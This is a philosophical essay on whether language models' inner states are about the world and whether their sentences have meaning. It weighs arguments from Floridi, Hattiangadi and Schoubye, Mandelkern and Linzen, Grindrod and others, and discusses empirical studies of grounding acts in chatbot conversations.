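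Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident, because they think language models satisfy the conditions of all the leading theories. They appeal to probes and interventions like those on Othello-GPT, and argue that training selects parameters much as evolution selects traits. As evidence of structure, they cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which GPT-3 learned to describe where a 1 was in a grid of 0s. After examples that covered only north and east, it could also identify south and west.

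Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a study of how GPT-4 applies words such as "mop". In one story, Jane ties thick cloth to a stick so that she can wipe up a spill, and John later uses it to wipe up another. GPT-4's answers, like people's, depended more on an object's form and on what someone did with it than on the maker's purpose. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as possible evidence that the model reasons about causes much as people do, though the researchers who ran the study were more cautious.

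This is a strong case that the models represent something, but a weaker one that they represent the world rather than the text, since a model that had learned only how people use "north" and "mop" might do equally well. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that structure alone doesn't determine what a state refers to, and they expect other conditions to help. For P, those about causes and selection are the most likely to help.

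### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the grounding problem instead of solving it. The people who wrote about Paris connected the word with the city by visiting it, by reading reliable documents, and by belonging to a community where people ask each other for reasons. The model learns from their text that people write "Paris is the capital of France". Floridi and his coauthors distinguish this from learning that Paris is the capital of France. They accept that some inner states may track features of the world, but regard this tracking as parasitic on the connections that people made.

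They present the argument in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how relations fit together. From a person's situation h, there are two routes to conclusions about the world. The person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or put a question to a model and interpret its output. The second route is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that everything the person takes from the model's output is also something they could have taken from the texts. Anything else is a hallucination. An Air Canada chatbot hallucinated in this sense when it invented a refund policy. So did a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna when it answered a question about programming, even though the answer was correct, because the company's own documents didn't support it.

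The scheme assumes that only people are connected to the world through experience and that only people interpret the output. It does not derive either claim mathematically. Floridi and colleagues deliberately leave out the inner workings of models, so their diagram contains nothing like P and can't show that P isn't about anything. Their conclusion depends on the further premise that a state has content of its own only if the system itself has engaged with the world.

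The uranium example is the best reply to that premise. Floridi and colleagues count testimony among the ways an author can be connected to Paris, so they can't reject a connection just because it is indirect. They could answer that someone who reads about uranium already has thoughts about metal, weight and danger from experience, while a text-only model has nothing like this to build on.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish *basic* representations from those that get their content partly from other representations. A person has some basic representations of their own, whereas a text-only model relies entirely on other people's. The disagreement is therefore about whether a system can take content from others before it has any of its own. Harnad would say it can't, but someone who explains content by function has no obvious reason to agree, because training can favour a state for tracking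 something even if the system learns about that thing only through others.

The fact that P got its content from people doesn't answer the original question of whether P is about Paris when nobody interprets it. Floridi and colleagues also write that "inheritance is not possession", but someone who inherits a house possesses it even though she didn't build it.

### The argument that models are anti-representational

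A more radical view is that we shouldn't explain language by representation. According to the philosopher Robert Brandom's *inferentialism*, the meaning of a sentence lies in what people may infer from it and what they may infer it from, by the standards of their community. For example, if you call something an apple, others will take you to be committed to its being a fruit. On this view, when you call a statement true, you are endorsing it rather than reporting that it matches the world. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) argues that this theory suits text-only language models better than theories based on representation.

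Arai and Tsugawa reason that a language model has contact with the world only through its training text, human feedback and what users type, and that people can change all of these as they like. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to believe it. They conclude that nothing guarantees that the model represents the world.

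However, a representation doesn't need a guarantee of accuracy. If everyone around a child told her that the capital of France was Lyon, she would have a false belief about France. It is natural to say that the model with the altered training text is likewise mistaken about apples, which requires it to have a state that is about them. Arai and Tsugawa could reply that the child might one day go to France and find out, while a text-only model depends entirely on what people tell it. This shows that the model can't discover certain errors for itself, but it may still make them.

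Inferentialism is also a theory of human language. If it is correct, human language doesn't get its meaning from representation either, so the theory doesn't support a contrast between people who represent the world and models that don't. In later work, though, Brandom argues that our concepts must be judged against a reality that exists independently of us. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that the theory fits the models imperfectly. Brandom's inferences connect whole propositions, whereas a network computes with continuously varying numbers, and he holds that only rational beings use concepts.

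### Do theories of content assume what they should explain?

The arguments for content in language models all rely on theories designed for animals and people. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Yiling Wu (2026) argues that these theories cannot explain how a system first comes to represent anything. Tree rings carry information, and a language model's vectors compress regularities in data. Wu is interested in a more demanding kind of state, one that is directed at something, that the system uses in a way sensitive to what the state is about, and that can be wrong by the system's own standards.

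According to Wu, each of the main theories describes a system already organised to have states about the world. In teleosemantics, selection determines what a state is about, given that other parts of the system use it as a guide. But using a state as a guide seems to mean treating it as a representation. If we explain this use by an earlier representation, we have to explain that one too, and so on. For P, the question is what makes the later layers respond to what P is about, and not just to a pattern of numbers.

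A teleosemanticist can reply by describing the use without mentioning content. Millikan explains the beaver's tail slap in terms of only danger, diving and the survival of the habit. On her account, for the slap to mean danger is for it to have these causes and this history. Similarly, researchers tracked the network that learned modular addition as it developed from random parameters to a working method, without having to assume at any stage that it already represented numbers.

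Yiling Wu anticipates a reply of this kind and answers that a physical description still doesn't explain why the states count as representations. But any theory of what something consists in faces a similar demand. Chemists who say that water is H₂O don't need a further fact to explain why H₂O counts as water, though they do need evidence that the identification is correct. A theory of representation needs such evidence too, and philosophers' disagreement about the frog is a reason to doubt that they have the right theory yet. This disagreement supports the conclusion that the theories are unproven, which is weaker than Wu's conclusion that they presuppose what they explain.

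Wu proposes a useful test for whether language models have representations, but doesn't claim to prove that they lack them. A system with representations should follow the content of a problem even where the statistics of language favor a different answer. Wu cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models did worse when familiar wording or associations no longer led to the right answer. Those models were much weaker than current ones, but the test is sound, and Williams's comparison of Canberra with Sydney would be one way to apply it to a model's inner states.

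Wu's requirement that a system be able to be wrong by its own standards is the hardest for P to meet. Othello-GPT may come closer, since it at first undid the researchers' changes to its inner board. But a thermostat also corrects deviations, so someone who accepts Wu's standard would probably want more than self-correction.

### Images, robot bodies and feedback on facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's inner states to be about the world, because what matters is what the training selects for. Their example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP succeeds if it pairs them correctly, and they doubt that this gives its states any function beyond matching. In some other systems, engineers connect an image-processing network to a language model and leave the language model's parameters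 unchanged, so its states keep whatever functions they had before.

The same is true of some robots. SayCan uses a language model to break a request, such as help with a spilled drink, into steps a robot can carry out. Its developers didn't train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. By contrast, RT-2's developers took a model that already handled text and images and trained it to control a robot. Training can then preserve a state that helps the robot pick up a cup because a cup was there.

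Images matter more to someone who explains content by causes or information. A photograph of the Eiffel Tower can activate a state for Paris without anyone having described the tower in words, even if the state's function hasn't changed. Arai and Tsugawa limit their main claim to text-only models and suggest that a version of inferentialism that includes perception could fit other models.

Floridi and colleagues accept that cameras and robots could provide partial grounding, but object that such systems process only digital representations of sensor data, which fall short of human experience. The first part of this objection would also count against human brains, which receive only nerve signals. The comparison with the richness of human experience is more reasonable, but it shows only that these systems have a poorer connection to the world than people do.

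Images could help a lot with a state that tracks cups but only a little with P, because a photograph of Paris doesn't show that it is the capital of France. People also learn such facts mostly from words.

Feedback can also depend on the world more directly than a judge's opinion does. When developers train a model to repair programs, they can run each repaired program and reward the model if it works. A state that tracks which line contains the fault then helps the model earn the reward because the fault is in that line, whatever anyone believes. On theories that explain content by function, this gives a stronger reason to think the state is about the fault than feedback from human judges gives in the case of P.

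### What each view implies about error

Suppose again that France has secretly moved its capital to Lyon and that P leads the model to answer "Paris". The views imply different explanations of the error.

| View | Is P in error? |
|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes, if feedback on accuracy gave P the function of tracking the capital. Prediction of text alone may not have done so. |
| Williams | Yes, if a match with the real capitals explains the model's success. If a match with patterns of words explains it, no. |
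| Goldstein and Levinstein | Yes, if P is one of the states that represent the world. |
| Floridi and colleagues | Not in its own right. The reader draws a false conclusion, but it isn't a hallucination, because reliable texts still support it. |
| Arai and Tsugawa | No, as long as the people who judge the answers accept "Paris". |
| Yiling Wu | Only if P can count as wrong by the system's own standards, which remains open. |

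Mistakes that people can already recognise are more useful as evidence. Suppose a model has learned only to predict text, and it says that the capital of Australia is Sydney because "Sydney" is the more likely word in that context. That answer is good by the standard of its training. Developers who then train the model for accuracy will count the same answer as wrong and adjust the parameters until the model says "Canberra". The model has the state behind the new answer because it was trained to a standard that the most likely word didn't meet. If the people judging the answers checked an atlas, it is reasonable to say that this state is about Australia's capital. The evidence is weaker for P, because the most likely word and the true answer were the same throughout training.

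## Whether the words a model produces have meaning

Suppose someone asks a language model where the mathematician Giuseppe Peano was born, and it writes "Peano was born in Cuneo". The answer seems to be true, because Peano was born in a village that belongs to Cuneo, a town in north-western Italy. But some philosophers deny that a model's sentences mean anything, and a sentence has to mean something to be true.

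### What a sentence means and what a speaker means

In English, "Peano was born in Cuneo" means that Peano was born in Cuneo, whoever says it. A speaker can use the sentence to mean something more. If you ask a friend whether Peano was German and she gives this answer, she also means that he wasn't.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained speaker meaning by intentions. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, summarises his analysis. A speaker means something by an utterance if she intends

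1. her audience to form a certain belief, or respond in some other way;
2. the audience to recognise that she intends this; and
3. that recognition to be part of the reason why they form the belief.

Your friend's answer meets all three conditions. If she had secretly left a biography of Peano open on your desk, hoping you would see the page about his childhood, she would have met only the first. You might have formed the same belief, but she wouldn't have told you anything.

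A sentence can have truth conditions even if nothing inside the machine that produces it is about the world. Imagine a quiz machine that prints cards at random from a stack written by a teacher. If it prints "Peano was born in Cuneo", the sentence is true, although the machine has no inner state about Peano. A system can also represent the world without producing meaningful sentences. A rat may represent the layout of a maze, but its squeaks are neither true nor false, and a network could contain an excellent map of Italy and print only gibberish. So evidence about a model's inner states doesn't by itself settle whether its words mean anything.

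### Montemayor on conversation

If one person at a bus stop points at the "Not in service" sign on an approaching bus and another person groans, they are jointly attending to the sign. They have also added to their *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions they share and take each other to share.

Montemayor (2021), in *Language and Intelligence*, argues that GPT-3 cannot do this. His argument is roughly:

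1. To converse, speakers must attend jointly to things and act together, with intentions and motives that they share.
2. Only in this way can they establish common ground, which no speaker can do alone.
3. GPT-3 has no communicative intentions or motives, so it cannot attend or act jointly with anyone.
4. So exchanges with GPT-3 only look like conversation.

In *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, Montemayor connects meaning with needs. Speakers have similar needs, so they value similar things in what they tell each other, and they hold each other to account. If a friend tells you something false about Cuneo, for example, you can complain that she misled you. GPT-3 may write exactly what a speaker should have said, but on his view it isn't trying to tell you anything. It produces those words because people wrote similar text to meet their own needs. Montemayor calls the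 result "farcical communication" and thinks it makes manipulation more likely.

This reasonably describes what an exchange with GPT-3 lacks, but the first premise seems too strong. You can read a letter from someone who died a century ago, even though the two of you have never attended to anything together. Montemayor's remarks in the 2020 symposium that Zimmermann and colleagues published raise a similar problem for his view. He complained that people's online communication had become detached from joint attention, but he presumably didn't think that people had stopped meaning anything by their posts.

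The argument is also about conversation, so it doesn't directly establish whether "Peano was born in Cuneo" is true when GPT-3 writes it. Montemayor says that joint action and attention make speakers' utterances meaningful, but this could be true of how a language gets its meanings without being true of every later use of it.

The third premise is harder to apply to current systems, because a person and an AI agent can work on the same program and respond to each other's latest changes. Montemayor could still reply that only one of them cares whether the program works, which returns to his argument about needs.

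### Whether models establish common ground

Linguists can study part of this by counting *grounding acts*, the things people say to make sure they understand each other. Someone who hears that Peano was born in Cuneo might ask for clarification ("Do you mean the mathematician?"), acknowledge the statement ("I see") or ask a follow-up question ("Did he grow up there?"). This is communicative grounding, which is different from referential grounding.

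Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took a hundred conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. At each point where the supporter, teacher or persuader had spoken, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. On average, its messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain a grounding act.

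The gap varied a lot between types of conversation. In emotional support, 28 per cent of people's messages contained a follow-up question, compared with 11 per cent of GPT-3.5's. People asked for clarification in 3 per cent of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. In the English lessons, the rate of follow-up questions was about 12 per cent for both.

Constant questions would be irritating, so the team also measured whether GPT-3.5 performed these acts at the same points in a conversation as people did. Agreement was low. A prompt that encouraged grounding raised the model's rate of follow-up questions in emotional support to 42 per cent, well above the human rate, but raised its rate of requests for clarification to only about 1 per cent.

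Shaikh and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences was partly to blame, because it rewards a model for answering at once, but their evidence is mixed. After such training, a version of the model Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions in emotional support conversations (16 per cent instead of 20) but acknowledged what people said more often (19 per cent instead of 12).

Two years later, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined records of real conversations with chatbots. Users asked for clarification in 6 per cent of their turns, and the chatbots in 2 per cent of theirs. Users also asked nearly sixteen times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots. In 45 per cent of their turns, the chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

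The team compared these records with conversations in which people played the assistant. These human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2 per cent of turns, so the threefold difference between users and chatbots may be due more to the assistant's role than to its being a machine. The role explains less of the other differences. Users asked only 1.7 times as many follow-up questions as the human assistants, who gave more than was needed in just 5 per cent of their turns. The tasks differed, however, so all these comparisons are rough.

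Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In one collection, 12 per cent of users' opening turns signalled a problem with understanding, but after one such turn, the next one did too 30 per cent of the time. The team collected about 1,800 requests in which a model had to decide whether to ask a question first, and found that the leading models of the time handled them poorly.

Newer work tries to measure more than the number of questions. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also measures situational awareness, learning and efficiency to test whether common ground has formed. Its first results are for GPT-4.1. It also cites research in which people and models worked together better after developers adapted the models to do more of the usual grounding behaviour. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) extends the comparison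 to models that take images as well as text.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) raises a problem that matters more as people use AI agents for months at a time. In earlier studies, the model could still see the whole conversation, but an agent may compress the conversation into a stored note and act on that note weeks later. Suppose you considered a hotel in Cuneo and decided against it. If the note records only that you are interested in hotels in Cuneo, the agent still has a fact about you but no record of what the two of you agreed.

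Most of the published figures come from models much older than GPT-6 Astra. They are good evidence that those models often presumed common ground instead of establishing it, but weaker evidence that language models can't establish it, since prompts and training changed how often the models asked questions. Even a model that asked all the right questions would not satisfy Montemayor, because he requires motives behind the questions.

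### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised an early version of a more radical doubt in 2020. They defined meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and a communicative intent, as Sambrotta recounts in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There* (2023). In their thought experiment, an octopus learns to imitate the messages that islanders send each other. It might send "Peano was born in Cuneo" at a suitable moment, but it has encountered only the forms, so on their view it cannot connect them with what anyone uses them to communicate. They expected the octopus to be exposed when an islander chased by a bear asked how to make a weapon out of sticks. A current model would give her sensible advice, so this test no longer separates models from people, but the claim about intent doesn't depend on the test.

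Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, develop that claim into an argument with two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kinds of intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models don't have these intentions and beliefs.
3. So what language models produce has no literal meaning.

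They deny that a model means something by its sentence in the way your friend meant that Peano wasn't German. They also deny that the sentence has even its ordinary English meaning.

They begin their defence of the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they naturally take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think her statement is still false, because she was talking about an animal. If so, her intention, rather than the most natural interpretation, determines what "bat" meant.

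Speakers' intentions also seem to help determine what many other words mean in context. If Sita says that Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, is quite tall, what she says is true compared with other boys his age but not compared with adults. After "Sita saw Maya from a distance", the sentence "She was wearing her red glasses" could be about either woman.

This shows at most that a model's ambiguous words lack a definite meaning. To extend the point to every word, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves and can be interpreted in infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker has to latch on to the conventions of one. Someone who says there is something in the boot may be talking about a car if she is speaking British English, or about footwear if she is speaking Canadian English. On this view, "Peano was born in Cuneo" has its English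 meaning only when its producer is in some sense using English.

They don't require a speaker to think about conventions. An *implicit* intention is enough, by which they mean a connection between an inner representation and behaviour. If Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", she thereby intends to talk about the animal.

They give several reasons for the second premise:

- Models divide text into tokens, which often aren't units of meaning.
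- The token for "bat" has the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in its calculations tells it that it is dealing with language.
- Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about tokens.
- Models usually pick each token partly at random. A model may write "Cuneo" on one occasion and "Turin" on the next, whereas the different wordings that a person might choose would all express the same belief.

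The point about "bat" holds only for the vector a token starts with, before self-attention adapts it to the context, as Grindrod explains in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2026). The point about proteins is true of the design, but a network trained on English has different parameters from one trained on proteins. A system trained to predict tokens might still have learned about other things in the process.

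A better reply for Hattiangadi and Schoubye is that any set of vectors could be interpreted in many ways. But that is also true of brain activity, and theories of representation try to explain what rules out the unwanted interpretations. Given Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of implicit intentions, their second premise depends largely on whether those theories apply to language models. If a model has a state that is about Cuneo, and that state leads it to write "Cuneo", it is hard to see what else an implicit intention would require. So, at least for words like "Cuneo", their argument is only as strong as the case against inner representation.

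### Reference through a community

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) approaches the question through the history of words. Suppose ants crawling over sand trace "Peano was born in Cuneo". The pattern is a coincidence and is not about Peano, even though you can read it. Now suppose Luke, a student, texts you the same sentence. He has heard of Peano only from a one-line article, which wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete.

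Luke's message is about Peano, even though his main belief about Peano is true of Gödel. He has never met Peano and couldn't tell the two men apart. His word refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Philosophers call this view *externalism* because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind.

Hilary Putnam gave similar examples for ordinary nouns. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has said something false. Her word refers to beeches because of its history and because she relies on people who know trees. Putnam also imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Its inhabitants' word "water" refers to their liquid and ours refers to H₂O, even if neither group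 knows any chemistry.

If Luke can refer to Peano after reading one sentence, a model's lack of experience is no reason to deny that its words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the forms in a model's training text have a history that connects them with things, whether or not the model has information about that history. This is their answer to the common objection that a model receives only forms, and that a form doesn't determine what it refers to. They therefore think the important question is whether the model belongs to a community that uses "Peano" to refer to Peano. They find it natural to say that it does, because it uses words much as the rest of us do, but they leave the question open. They also don't argue that the model itself refers to Peano, which could be false even if its word "Peano" refers to him.

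They end with a man called Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and lets him reply. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would agree that if he wrote "Peano was born in Cuneo", he would be referring to Peano. This is a strong case against requiring sensory contact for reference, but a weaker one against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, since Izzy presumably has intentions.

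### Replies to deference and conceptual role

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but argue that intentions are still necessary. They point out that Saul Kripke, one of externalism's founders, required an intention too. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, your word no longer refers to the emperor, even though you got it from people who were talking about him. To borrow a name's reference, you have to intend to use the name as they did. Luke does this without thinking about it, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model can't do it.

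The two sides are closer than they seem, because Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a speaker may need a very minimal intention of this kind, one that a small child could have, and they leave open whether a model could have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a general intention to follow the community isn't enough, since many words need a more specific one. If you had named your aardvark Peano, for example, the general intention wouldn't settle whether the model's sentence was about the mathematician or your pet.

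Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever try to explain reference without intentions. On their view, a name used by a system refers to the main source of the information that the system associates with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of the information associated with the name, a bank's chatbot would be referring to the boxer when it told another Muhammad his credit score. This would be a serious problem for a model that treated the name the same way everywhere, but a model's later vectors for "Muhammad" depend on the rest of the conversation, so they could distinguish different people, much as you do with two friends who share a name.

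Others appeal to *conceptual role*, the idea that a word gets its meaning from its part in reasoning. The clearest example is "and". You can infer each of A and B from "A and B", and you can infer "A and B" once you have both. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill suggest that models can acquire meanings like this from text alone, since the relevant relations hold between words.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern. An AND-gate gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high, but its voltages have no meaning. The pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only if A and B already express something that can be true or false, and they have argued that a model's sentences don't. This reply won't persuade someone who rejects that main argument. A defender of conceptual role would also say that a sentence gets its meaning from a whole network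 of inferences. "Peano was born in Cuneo" implies that Peano was born in Italy and is incompatible with "Peano was born in Turin". No simple circuit has a role like that, though one can still ask how relations between words could pick out one particular town.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald offer another answer, based on copying. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the photocopier intends nothing. They argue that a model's new sentences can derive meaning from its training text in a similar way, because training makes the model sensitive to whether text is *intelligible*, meaning that someone could understand it by the conventions of the language.

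Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a thought experiment. Suppose people had always written the same strings of words but meant very different things by them. A model trained on those strings would have the same parameters and produce the same outputs, so, they argue, it can't be sensitive to intelligibility. But its outputs would still be intelligible in that other language, and an externalist would expect them to mean something different there, just as "water" does on Putnam's Twin Earth. The example shows that the model's parameters alone don't fix what its words mean, which externalists already believe.

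### Names and the function of words

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) starts from a difference between words and thoughts. Words belong to a system that already has meanings before a new speaker learns it, while many mental states, such as perceptions, don't depend on any such system. So a theory of how thoughts get their content may be wrong for a model's sentences. Grindrod doubts that training a model to predict the next token gives its inner states content, but thinks its words can have meaning anyway.

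He takes one account from Gareth Evans, who described the use of a name as a practice with two kinds of participant. *Producers* can recognise the person and add new information about them. For Peano, they would have included his parents and neighbours. *Consumers* rely on the information that circulates with the name. Nobody alive today has met Peano, so we are all consumers of his name, but we still refer to him when we use it.

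Grindrod suggests that a language model is a consumer too. It has stored a good deal of the information associated with "Peano", and can rephrase it or add to it on request. You can be a producer for your neighbour's name, but a text-only model can't. This view preserves part of what sceptics believe, since the model depends on people who have had more direct contact with the things they name.

Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a naming practice, mainly because several people can have the same name. Grindrod drops this condition. He mentions a proposal by Eliot Michaelson that later events can help settle what a word referred to. If you respond to "Peano was born in Cuneo" by asking what he proved, and the conversation goes on about mathematics, that may be enough to rule out the aardvark as the referent.

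Grindrod's other account comes from Ruth Millikan, who explains words and inner states by their functions. People keep using a word because it is useful to both speakers and hearers. They keep using sentences that state facts because these often give hearers true beliefs. A particular sentence gets this function from earlier sentences of its kind, even if nobody believes it this time and no mental state accompanies it.

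On this account, "Peano was born in Cuneo" has its usual meaning if the model reproduces the words because of what they have done for people. The ants' pattern doesn't meet this condition because it isn't a copy of anything. Grindrod also excludes a program that chooses each word based only on the one before it. He argues that a language model, unlike this program, has picked up some of the reasons people use a word where they do.

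This line is hard to draw sharply because the simple program also took its words from people who used them for a purpose. By Millikan's standard, each word might keep its function even when the whole sentence was an accident. Grindrod acknowledges that a word's function explains a model's use of the word differently from a person's, and that this needs more study.

His best point against Hattiangadi and Schoubye comes from Emma Borg. People may have needed intentions to set up the conventions of a language, but it doesn't follow that every later use needs one. For example, a program at a railway station might join recorded words to announce that the 10.15 to Cuneo is late. Nobody formed an intention about this particular announcement, but it is false if the train is on time.

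Hattiangadi and Schoubye could trace a recording's meaning to the engineers who decided what it should convey, but no engineer decided what a language model should convey by "Cuneo". The model's developers do intend people to read its output as English, which seems enough to rule out the infinitely many other languages it could be interpreted in. But that intention wouldn't determine which Muhammad or which bat a sentence is about. Grindrod accepts that words such as "that" remain difficult, because theories that do without intentions often rely on pointing or tone of voice, which a text-only model lacks. So a model's sentence could have its ordinary English meaning and still leave open something that a human speaker's intention would have settled.

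### Where the sides agree

Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that someone who reads "Peano was born in Cuneo" in a model's output can learn where Peano was born. They say that the reader gives the sentence an *ersatz* meaning by pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote it. The pretence is useful because it often leads to true beliefs. If they are right, though, nobody has told the reader anything, and she has learned about Peano more in the way that she learns the temperature from a thermometer.

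Leighton argues that the two sides mostly agree about what models do. The models' outputs help people coordinate, support some inferences and rule out others, and change when someone corrects them. The two sides disagree about what more a system needs before its words have meaning. Leighton goes too far in listing the absence of mental states among the points of agreement, since some philosophers think models may have beliefs. But the rest of the description is hard to dispute. All sides also accept that people originally gave the words their meanings.

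Leighton thinks that models respond to the rules of a language but aren't responsible for following them. Sambrotta thinks that a system uses language only if we can hold it responsible, and that we can't do this with current models because they can't appreciate praise or punishment. Responsibility seems more plausible as a condition on making a promise than on producing a true sentence. If a model writes that Peano was born in Turin and you show it the correct birthplace in an encyclopaedia, it will probably correct the sentence, though it is much less clear that it is responsible for the mistake.
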